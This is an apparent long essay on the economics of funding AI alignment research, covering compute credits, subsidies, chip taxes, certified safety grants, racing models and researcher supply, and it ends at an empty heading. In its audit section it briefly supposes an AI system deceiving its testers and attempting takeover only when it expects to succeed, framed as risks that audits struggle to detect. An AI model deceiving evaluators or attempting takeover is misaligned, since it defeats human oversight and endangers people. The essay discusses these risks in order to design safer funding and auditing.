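The publication terms at Thinking Machines Lab are a drawback of its compute credits. Recipients need the company's written approval before publishing work that refers to it or uses its materials. Those materials include its services, so the condition probably covers most research done with Tinker credits. The terms set no deadline for the company's reply. An organisation can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides them, and the company may intend only to protect confidential information. But under the standard terms,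 a researcher who found a serious flaw in Tinker would need permission to publish the finding. A right to see papers 30 days before publication would protect the company's secrets almost as well without letting it block the findings.

Credits can also distort a study without any pressure from the donor. Suppose a group wants to compare five developers' models and has free credits for two of them. It will be tempted to test those two thoroughly and the others lightly or not at all, so the published results will cover the companies that gave credits in the most detail. A funder could prevent this by paying for the other three. Credits for a model don't distort a study that is only about that model.

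### Who else could provide the computing?

Publicly provided compute makes researchers less dependent on any one company. NAIRR only partly achieves this, because every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. A group planning to criticise one of those partners has an obvious reason to ask.

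Publicly provided compute also depends on continued government funding. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent centre to run NAIRR. It had advertised a single award of $35 million for the work (NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). Congress had not given NAIRR itself permanent status, although senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it formally (MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*).

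Another NSF programme will spend $100 million on up to ten regional centres. Universities, philanthropists, companies and state governments will contribute to the computing, while the NSF money will pay for coordination, staff development and training. This could make it easier to find people who can use the chips. EuroHPC is much larger, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and Nagar and Eaves say researchers can use it for free. But it covers every science that needs a supercomputer, so alignment can expect only a small share of the budget.

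A public cluster can run open-weight models, but it needs the developer's consent to run a closed one. For closed models, a philanthropist or a government could collect credits from several developers and let independent reviewers distribute them. The developers would agree in advance not to choose the projects or approve the papers. They would still see what researchers typed into their models, but no single company could end a group's funding because it disliked the results.

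Someone also has to check that the recipients do alignment research. NAIRR allows work on general improvements to AI, and even a safety project can produce them. One of Thinking Machines Lab's suggested topics is training models to defend computer systems better while improving their ability to attack as little as possible. A failed attempt could produce a model that is better at attacking. The company also receives a permanent licence to use the research in its own products, although its terms require an open licence for published results, so anyone may use them.

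Anthropic monitors for misuse, so it would miss a project that followed every rule while making models more powerful. Progress reports should reveal more. NAIRR requires them, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* offers scheduled meetings for up to six months. But closer monitoring also lets a company learn sooner what its critics are finding. An independent distributor could read the reports instead and tell the company only that a project had kept to its plan. Such checks matter most when the recipient is itself developing advanced models, because cheap computing could help it compete.

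## What happens when the recipient is racing to build more capable AI?

A frontier developer can use cheap computing to train a stronger model, and rivals who see it receive help may change their own plans. In some economists' models of this situation, a funder who makes computing cheaper raises the chance of a disaster, even though the developers spend part of the saving on safety.

### Cheaper computing for everyone

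Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing and divide it between safety and performance. If a developer uses X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it gets

p = B X_p^β

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the developer's system, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A and B are the developer's productivity in the two kinds of work, and α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with computing. θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer puts more computing into safety.

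A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms every developer. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race. In a second version, only the winner can.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

s = (A / B^θ) X_s^α X_p^(−θβ)

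so a developer that multiplies both kinds of computing by c multiplies its odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative and the bigger developer is the more dangerous one. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition decides what happens when the price changes for a set of identical developers. Cheaper computing lowers safety if θ exceeds α/β and raises it if θ is smaller.

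The table shows what happens when two developers both double their computing, if α and β are 0.5 and each starts with odds of 4 to 1.

| θ | Change in each developer's odds of safety | Chance that each is safe | Chance that both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | – | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% | 68% |
| 1 | none | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 77% | 59% |

Nobody has measured θ for the failures that matter most. It is probably low for everyday reliability, and could be negative for a product like a self-driving car, which few people will buy unless it is both capable and safe. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that language models become more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grow, but that evidence concerns ordinary conversation. A system that can deceive its testers may be far harder to make safe than one that can't, which would mean a high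 θ.

The result is also less certain than a theorem. The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues calculated the outcome for many combinations of parameters and kept the claims that held in every case they tried.

### A tax on AI chips

Jones left open whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, such a tax raises money for safety. It also makes all computing more expensive, which helps only if θ is above α/β.

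Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing, $10 million of it for safety and $90 million for performance. If a 10 percent tax leaves its total spending unchanged, it gets computing worth $90.9 million before tax, and the government collects $9.1 million. With α and β still at 0.5, the developer's odds of safety change as follows.

| What happens to the revenue | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
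| The government spends it on something else | × 0.98 | × 1.02 |
| It pays for safety computing on top of the developer's own | × 1.38 | × 1.45 |
| It pays for safety computing, and the developer drops its own | × 0.95 | × 0.95 |

At this rate, the gain comes almost entirely from the revenue rather than the higher price, whatever θ is. The developer was spending so little on safety that an extra $9.1 million almost doubles the total. But the whole gain depends on the developer keeping up its own safety spending. If it moves that money to performance, the tax leaves the developer slightly more dangerous than before. As with other outside funding, the developer is less likely to do this if the revenue pays for research that developers neglect.

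The case for the tax therefore doesn't depend much on knowing θ, but taxing every chip has other drawbacks. Hospitals and film studios would pay the tax as well as frontier developers, and data centres would tend to move to countries that don't charge it. Jensen and colleagues also argue that governments may regulate too lightly because they want their own developers to beat foreign ones.

### Why a modest subsidy can backfire

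A funder might prefer to help only the developer it trusts most. In the model, a subsidy to one developer always makes a safe outcome nearly certain if it is large enough to bring that developer's price of computing close to zero. A smaller subsidy often lowers the chance of a safe outcome because of how a lead affects each developer's incentives.

If a developer's chance of winning is q, a 1 percent improvement in its performance raises that chance by about q(1 − q) percentage points, or 0.25 points when two developers are evenly matched. Suppose a subsidy lets one of them double the computing it spends on performance. With β at 0.5, its performance rises by 41 percent and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59 percent. Another 1 percent improvement would still raise that chance by 0.24 points, so the developer is under almost as much pressure to improve performance as before, and it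 now has a more capable system to make safe.

When a subsidy puts one developer ahead, its rival has less to lose from a disaster. Suppose the prize for winning the race is worth $1 billion and a disaster would cost each developer $200 million. When the two are level, cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $7 million to each. After the subsidy, it is worth $7.9 million to the leader and $6.1 million to the rival. The rival therefore has less reason to spend on safety but just as much reason to catch up.

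When one developer has a 99 percent chance of winning, by contrast, extra performance is worth almost nothing to it, and each percentage point of safety is worth $11.9 million. But a 99 percent chance requires 99 times the rival's performance, which takes about 9,800 times as much performance computing when β is 0.5. Even a 90 percent chance takes 81 times as much. The rival would cut some of its own spending, which would help widen the gap, but no philanthropist could pay for an advantage this large over a well-funded competitor, and few governments would want to.

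The large subsidy also works only if a disaster would harm the losing developer, since otherwise a rival with no hope of winning would have no reason to be careful. And the subsidised developer must value performance only as a way to win. If its leaders want powerful AI soon for its own sake, the developer will keep spending on performance after its rivals have given up.

Subsidising a careful developer doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one of the two definitions of "careful" that Jensen and colleagues try, the careful developer believes safety is expensive, while its rival thinks it is cheap. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is wildly overconfident, a half-price offer to the careful developer is better than the same offer to the rival. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer.

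If the careful developer is instead defined as the one that fears a disaster more, it is often better to help its rival. A subsidy to the careful developer drives the rival to cut corners, while a careful developer that falls a little behind doesn't cut many. In an early blog post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen got the same answer even when the careful developer was also better at producing safety. He suspected that this came from assuming any developer could cause a disaster. If only the leader could cause one, a developer with no hope of winning could drop out without doing harm.

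I don't think this means funders should seek out reckless companies to support, because the result changes with the risk assumptions and a real funder would not know which set applied. But the result does undermine the usual defence of giving a favoured developer cheap chips, which is that the developer means well. Jensen takes a similar view in his summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. He thinks changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do much better.

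### Paying for safety instead of computing

Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu took up that idea in a follow-up paper, which Jensen outlines in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. They compare a discount on computing for safety research only, a discount on all computing for developers that reach a set level of safety, and a penalty for developers that fall short of that level. Roughly speaking, all three improve safety more than a subsidy that developers can use as they like. The discount on all computing and the penalty can do considerably better than the safety-only discount on both safety and cost.

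The production functions show why. The table uses the earlier developer, with $10 million of safety computing and $90 million for performance, and assumes that θ is 1.5, so growth alone makes the developer more dangerous. The developer never spends more than $100 million of its own money.

| Offer | Funder pays ($m) | Safety computing ($m) | Performance computing ($m) | Change in odds of safety |
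|---|---|---|---|---|
| General grant of 30 | 30 | 13 | 117 | × 0.94 |
| 75% off safety computing, elasticity 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 95 | × 1.36 |
| 75% off safety computing, elasticity 1 | 30 | 40 | 90 | × 2 |
| Grant of 30 if the odds double | 30 | 40 | 90 | × 2 |
| Penalty unless the odds double | 0 | 28.4 | 71.6 | × 2 |

The general grant makes the developer slightly more dangerous, because the developer spends nine-tenths of the money on performance. The safety-only discount does better, but how much better depends on how the developer responds. With an elasticity of 0.5, the developer halves its own safety spending and moves $5 million to performance. With an elasticity of 1, it doesn't change its own spending, and the discount achieves as much as the certified grant for the same money.

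Under a certified grant, the developer can collect the $30 million only if its odds of safety double. With $130 million in all, it can double them only by spending at least $40 million on safety. It still has its $90 million for performance computing, so it loses nothing by accepting.

If everyone complies with a penalty, the funder pays only the cost of audits. The developer has to move $18.4 million from performance to safety, which lowers its performance by about 11 percent. If an equal rival doesn't do the same, the developer's chance of winning drops from 50 to 47 percent. With a $1 billion prize, that drop lowers its expected winnings by about $29 million.

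But if both developers face a penalty of $30 million, each does better to comply, whatever the other does. If both comply, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning and a disaster is less likely, so both are better off. Jensen makes this point about races that work like a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a cautious race but no one can risk being cautious alone. Developers might even ask for a heavier penalty if a light one would not hold their rivals to the agreement.

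The penalty has to grow with the prize. In the example, a $100 billion prize requires a fine of almost $3 billion. That is a lot for a start-up, but it is easier to collect than damages after a catastrophe, because the developer pays when it fails the audit and still has a business to pay from. Another difficulty is that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, as Guerreiro and colleagues show in work that Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

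Only a government can impose such a penalty. A philanthropist who wants to use a safety threshold has to offer money for meeting it.

### What the auditor has to measure

The audit must judge how safe the developer will be after it receives the subsidy, because the subsidy can make a developer that passed unsafe enough to fail. Suppose a developer has safety odds of 4 to 1, just enough to pass, and wins half-price computing. It then doubles the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, and it would no longer pass the audit.

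Certification differs from picking the most careful developer because any developer can qualify. A rival without the first certificate can earn one too, instead of cutting corners to catch up. The promise covers the system the developer will build, and the developer's past record matters only as evidence about that system.

Spending is a poor measure of safety. If a rule required developers to put 20 percent of their computing into safety, a developer that doubled all its computing would still comply, but with a more dangerous system. The rule would also reward developers for relabelling other work as safety. The auditor needs an estimate of the chance that the finished system causes serious harm in the settings where the developer will use it, including inside the company before any release.

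In the model, the auditor knows A, α and θ, so it can work out the resulting safety from the developer's spending plan. A real auditor doesn't know these values and would have to test the system after it was built, when the developer would already have spent the subsidy. A funder could partly solve this by paying in stages and holding back a large final payment until the tests are complete.

It is also hard to rule out rare failures by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries, an auditor needs about 3,000 realistic tries without a failure. This is feasible for bad medical advice, but not for a takeover attempt that a system might make only once, when it expected to succeed. For such risks an auditor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the developer could detect and stop an attempt, and any threshold will depend partly on judgement.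 Safety scores that merely rise with general capability would not be enough, for reasons given earlier.

ZEW, a German economic research institute, has proposed that the European Union pay for safety results in this way. Any qualified institution could compete, using any technology. ZEW compares the scheme to advance market commitments for vaccines, in which governments promise to buy a vaccine that does not exist yet. Governments can wait for a trial to show whether a vaccine protects people before paying, but a prize for safe AI would need an equally convincing test, which researchers would first have to invent.

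### Rewards and penalties when the risk is unknown

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, defend rewards on different grounds. In their model, developers punish and reward one another, although Jensen and colleagues describe the paper as a study of government taxes and subsidies. A careful developer can slow down a reckless one, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up another careful developer by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

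In this race, a reckless developer moves s times as fast as a careful one but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers copy strategies that have done well for others. When s is 1.5, they settle on caution without any help if the risk of disaster is above 78 percent. If the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more by being careful, but recklessness spreads anyway. Below 33 percent, they earn more by being reckless.

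Punishment works better than reward in the middle range. It can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target, whereas a reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. But very effective punishment also suppresses recklessness in the low range, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. Rewards do not have this side effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that strong penalties suit technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft.

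That conclusion depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues compare only the developers' own payoffs, so a 30 percent chance of disaster seems worth taking for a 50 percent gain in speed. If outsiders also lose ten times what a careful developer would have earned, caution is better for developers and outsiders combined whenever the risk of disaster exceeds about 4 percent. If they lose 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent. For a catastrophe that could kill many people, strict penalties go too far at hardly any level of risk.

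Rewards also look harmless here because of the assumption that a careful developer stays careful at any speed. Jensen and colleagues instead assume that more capable systems are harder to make safe, so enough help can make even a careful developer dangerous. I find their assumption more realistic for frontier AI.

One result from Han and colleagues does support outside funding. Developers that pay for rewards lose out to careful developers that accept rewards but give none, so paying for rewards stays rare. A government or foundation that pays for the rewards doesn't have this disadvantage because it is not in the race.

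### Ordinary errors and the customers who benefit

As Trout argued, competition can also encourage safety when customers notice the failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of these errors. Both the agencies and the supplier can reduce the errors by training the model on more safety data, and the error rate falls as a power of the amount of data, as it does in many machine-learning experiments.

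The supplier invests first and bargains over its fees afterwards. Suppose it could spend $7 million on safety training that would save the agencies $10 million. If the two sides split the gain equally, fees rise by $5 million and the supplier loses money, so it does not invest. The supplier can therefore invest too little, both for the industry's profits and for the market as a whole. A 50 percent subsidy would lower its cost to $3.5 million and make the training worthwhile. The agencies could also agree in advance to pay for the training.

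The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because each hopes to take customers from the others. A subsidy can therefore correct more if it goes to the supplier.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment whether it applies to the supplier or to its customers, although a strict one lowers profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* describes a study by other researchers in which rules aimed at the customers let the supplier cut its own spending, for example on outside audits, and rely on the customers' spending. Tsoy attributes a similar effect in a model by Laufer and colleagues to that model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

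None of this applies to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy deliberately leaves out. He assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful and that accidents are common enough for customers to care about. Where both assumptions hold, the race to build more capable AI need not undermine a subsidy to a frontier developer.

### Who should give up the computing?

If the supply of chips is limited, using more for safety research leaves fewer for everything else. Gan asks whether those chips should come from the developer's customers or its capability research. His model follows one developer from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Half the computing goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers.

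Taking chips from customers reduces their services immediately but delays nothing. Taking chips from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays the day when capability research ends and its half of the chips can serve customers. The better choice depends on how valuable those chips would be to customers. If customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all computing, the delay is the greater loss, so it is better to take chips from customers now. Below that share, it is better to take some from capability research.

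That threshold holds for one set of assumptions. A developer that puts a larger share of its chips into research loses less time when it gives some of them up. Above a share of about 64 percent, the answer switches to capability research, even if customers could use every chip the developer released. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers.

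How much the risk falls depends on how high it starts. Gan supposes that customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, giving up more early on. If full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted much of the rest to the same example. He also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months and that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing.

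The timing is probably more useful to a funder than the exact threshold. Safety knowledge gained early protects against every later system, and chips are worth less to customers early on because the models are weaker. So a funder that expects to support safety computing throughout such a period should spend more at the beginning than later.

A general chip tax reduces the computing used both to serve customers and to do capability research. A government that wanted to reduce only the computing used for research could try taxing only training. Gan notes that cloud companies can distinguish training from serving customers, but that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research.

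### Does more safety research end the race?

Gan's figures for a single developer leave out competition, which his companion paper suggests matters more than the supply of safety computing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers who compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. They finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months if a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together.

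| Policy for all three developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race, with 5% of computing for safety | 75% |
| Race, with 25% of computing for safety | 53.6% |
| Common limit on capability research | 4.1% |

Slowing down removes nearly all of the risk, while five times as much safety computing removes less than a third. Part of this gap comes from the assumptions. Half of safety learning proceeds at the same rate regardless of computing, and the other half grows only with the square root of safety's share of computing, so five times the share makes learning just 1.6 times as fast. But even a small safety programme learns almost four times as much in 69 months as in 18. The delay would be worth much less if safety researchers could learn little until they could study the more advanced systems.

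In the model, another month of delay at full speed would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the harm each developer ignores would together justify refusing a delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.75 points. The rest of the resistance comes from the prize for winning the race. A subsidy for safety research does not compensate a developer for losing customers to a faster rival. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

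A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. In the cases Gan calculates, adding developers also makes the race more dangerous. According to Gan's summary, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, announced by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), reaches the related conclusion that dividing the industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. A funder that helps a new company enter the race on a promise to be safer has to weigh that promise against the danger of adding a competitor.

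Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that developers might slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety advances at a constant rate that neither firm controls, which is a reasonable way to represent research paid for by outsiders. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Once it passes that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

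Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development and the firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. Both would then prefer pacing to racing if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year. If outside funding raised the speed of safety to 90 percent of the maximum, pacing would reduce annual growth by only 1 percentage point, and a risk equivalent to just over 1 percent a year would be enough for both to prefer it.

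The firms do not always end up with the outcome they both prefer. When the risk is low, racing can be an equilibrium but keeping to a safe pace cannot. In a middle range either can be, so two firms that expect each other to race will race, even though they could have kept to a safe pace. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes a safe pace sustainable in more cases and racing in fewer. But Fudenberg and Koh show that some racing equilibria survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of development, because each firm still profits from being ahead of the other.

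They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities secret for a while. A firm that breaks an agreement can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. Funding the monitoring of what developers have built but not released could therefore let each of them slow down without having to trust the other, which funding their safety research can't do.

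## Can more money buy more research, or do people and good projects run short?

Outside funding speeds up safety research only if groups can use the money to get more work done. Most people who could do it already have jobs, and when funders offer more money for the same few people, much of it can go to higher pay.

### Higher pay or more researchers?

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each earn $200,000 a year, and its entire $20 million budget goes to their pay. Funders then raise the budget by 10 percent, to $22 million. If nobody else can do the work, groups bid for the same 100 people until each earns $220,000, and the extra $2 million buys no more research.

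The outcome depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. In the example it is zero. If it were 1, the extra money would raise pay and the number of researchers by about 5 percent each, giving the field 105 researchers on about $210,000. With a supply elasticity of λ, the share of a small increase in funding that buys more research is

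λ / (1 + λ)

Larger increases follow the same pattern. If funding grows by a factor of g, the number of researchers grows by a factor of g^(λ/(1+λ)).

Extra researchers cost more than their salaries because the higher pay needed to attract them also goes to everyone already in the field. At a supply elasticity of 1, the $2 million pays for five more researchers, at a total cost of $400,000 each. At an elasticity of 4, it pays for about eight, at roughly $250,000 each.

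This reduces how much extra research funders get from money that groups spend on pay. In the earlier example, an uncapped 1:1 match added a dollar of alignment spending for each dollar from the funder. If the field's supply elasticity is 1, only about 50 cents of that added dollar buys extra research. The rest goes to higher pay, which may persuade students to enter the field, but they will take years to arrive.

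### What happened to American scientists

The best-known evidence on this problem is Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and he argues that the number of scientists responds little to pay. Using wages from a large official survey, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

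Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because some of the money raises researchers' wages instead of buying more research. If so, a policy that seems to produce a dollar of extra research produces 67 to 77 cents' worth. Companies without federal money also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research. Tax-credit studies that measure only spending also count higher wages as extra research.

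Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that the United States had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them. He thought the way higher education was organised limited universities' response, and he proposed programmes to increase the number of scientists and engineers directly.

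Tax credits, matching grants and most other grants for alignment research subsidise demand for researchers, while fellowships and paid training subsidise the supply. If a year of training costs $100,000 and half the trainees stay in the field, each new researcher costs $200,000 to train, plus a salary of $200,000 a year. Recruiting one more researcher by raising everyone's pay costs $400,000 a year, including that researcher's salary, if the supply elasticity is 1 (a 1% raise attracts 1% more researchers).

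### Recruiting from the rest of machine learning

Goolsbee studied a market in which the government paid for a large share of all research. Alignment funders are small buyers in the much larger market for machine-learning researchers, so they face a different elasticity of labor supply.

Suppose the total number of machine-learning researchers is fixed, and other employers hire 0.5 percent fewer of them for each 1 percent rise in pay. If alignment employs a share a of the total, the supply elasticity for alignment is

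λ = 0.5 × (1 − a) / a

An employer with half the market faces an elasticity of 0.5, so only a third of any extra money buys research. For an employer with 2 percent of the market, the elasticity is 24.5 and 96 percent of the extra money buys research, because a tiny rise in pay attracts enough people from other employers. Nobody has measured these numbers for alignment, but the calculation suggests Goolsbee's result applies better to the few people who already specialise in alignment than to the machine-learning researchers who could join them.

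Hiring from the larger pool is difficult because frontier developers largely set the level of pay. A non-profit that offers $200,000 will struggle to hire someone who earns $600,000 at a developer, unless that person cares enough about the work to take the pay cut. Many people who care that much have presumably moved already. When developers bid against one another, salaries rise and each alignment dollar buys less research, no matter how few people the field hires.

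Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 may make such moves easier. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell their shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Someone who no longer needs a salary can afford to work for a non-profit. But the same fortunes may attract other researchers to AI companies that have not yet listed. Most Anthropic employees cannot sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to know which effect is larger.

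The effect of a hire also depends on which team the recruit leaves. Hiring from a developer's alignment team mostly moves alignment research from one employer to another, while hiring from its capability team adds an alignment researcher and may slow capability research a little until the developer finds a replacement.

Other subjects can supply people too. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Astral Codex Ten reported in September 2026 that the institute aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. The blog suggests the institute to mathematicians who wonder what work AI will leave for them in their subject. If the institute meets its targets, the supply of mathematicians is fairly elastic, though it will take longer to find out whether they do useful alignment research.

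### Mentors and founders

A good machine-learning engineer may not know which alignment questions are worth asking. Newcomers learn this mainly from experienced researchers, who have little time to teach. If 100 researchers can each supervise two newcomers a year, the field can train 200 a year. Doubling newcomers' stipends would attract more applicants but wouldn't raise that limit.

Acceptance rates at training programmes are hard to interpret, because a programme that takes 5 percent of applicants might lack money, mentors or suitable candidates. The same applies to the Alignment Project, which funded 60 of more than 800 applications. Better evidence would be whether a programme adds places when its budget grows, and whether the people it narrowly rejects go on to do good alignment research elsewhere.

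Training also takes mentors away from their own research. Suppose a trainee takes up a fifth of a mentor's year, has a 50 percent chance of staying in the field, and at first does half as much useful work as the mentor. The field then recovers the mentor's time about ten months after the training ends, or 22 months after it begins. The training would therefore be a loss for a funder who thinks only the next 18 months matter, but an excellent investment over five years.

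People who can start and run an organisation may be scarcer still. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new technical AI safety organisations and of services that support them. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more to exceptional teams with a strong record. Applicants can choose from a list of suggested ideas. Since Coefficient Giving is offering both money and ideas, it evidently considers founders the scarcer resource.

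Funders can partly cause such a shortage themselves. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduces a July 2026 discussion with Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger, asks whether there are enough "talented operators" to absorb the new money, and whether people in technology are too obsessed with finding them. Funders who back only people who have already built an organisation will find few of them in a young field. Project Tailwind's smaller grants are a way to try out other people before committing $20 million.

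New organisations also compete with governments for staff. In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He hopes that philanthropy will build expertise that regulators can hire later. In the meantime, a well-funded non-profit may find its best candidates at those institutes and grow partly by taking their staff.

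### Who chooses the projects?

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. The estimate is loose, and Hazell is trying to persuade more people to become grantmakers. If 30 to 60 people distributed the roughly $550 million that philanthropists gave in 2025, each handled $9 million to $18 million on average. If giving triples in 2026 and the number of grantmakers stays the same, that average rises to between $28 million and $55 million. At the top of that range, a grantmaker who works 220 days a year would have to commit $250,000 a day.

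Hiring more grantmakers looks cheap. A grantmaker who costs $300,000 a year and handles $30 million needs to make those grants only 1 percent more useful to cover that cost. But money alone does not produce good grantmakers, because the job requires many of the same skills as leading research.

A shortage of grantmakers can also look like a shortage of good projects. Hazell explains that, besides judging proposals, grantmakers look for founders and design grants that nobody has applied for. When there are too few grantmakers, some good projects never become proposals.

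Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, thought by early 2025 that a lack of grantmakers, due partly to trouble hiring people with the right technical knowledge, had held back its technical safety funding too much. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

A year later, Coefficient Giving expected to turn down even good proposals. Both statements can be true if many projects are good but few are excellent, or if the field produced more strong projects in between. Either way, the number of rejected applications is little help in judging how much more money alignment research could use. A funder would need to know how good the best rejected project was.

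### How much money is coming?

Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year covers new giving to all causes. It starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that the projection assumes both companies list and donors spend 10 percent of those assets each year. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so the new money would add about 6.5 percent.

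Only half of the first condition has been met. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, but OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

The spending rate is also in doubt. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, expects AI donors to behave like earlier rich donors and pay out at rates "closer to the floor than the ceiling". If they spent 5 percent a year, $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year. Many may use donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors recommend grants over time and have no annual payout requirement. By contrast, the head of one such fund provider told KSL that people who see AI's effects every day will want to give soon.

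*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what people connected with Anthropic have promised. The first three rows of the table use a share price of $95, and the last uses the listing price of $83.

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | No timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
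| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | $53 billion | Depends on employees honouring their pledges |
| Seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding, sales restricted for up to 365 days |

Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving employees at 3:1 and from newer ones at 1:1. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Because these pledges already exist, persuading an employee to choose an alignment group redirects the matching money without increasing the total. That is still a very good use of a fundraiser's time, because each dollar the employee gives can bring the group up to three more.

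It is unknown how much of the money will reach alignment research. UA.News reports that TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest it will probably go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment, $200 million, is for studying AI's effects on workers.

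Even a small share of the $40 billion would greatly increase funding for AI safety. One percent is $400 million, as much as Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Five percent is $2 billion, which would raise the philanthropic total from $550 million in 2025 to $2.55 billion, about 4.6 times as much. If all of the new total were spent on pay and the supply elasticity were 1, there would be 2.2 times as many researchers, each paid 2.2 times as much. At an elasticity of 4, there would be 3.4 times as many, each paid 1.4 times as much. These estimates apply if the field has time to adjust. If the money arrived suddenly, pay would rise more.

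### What if AI shares fall?

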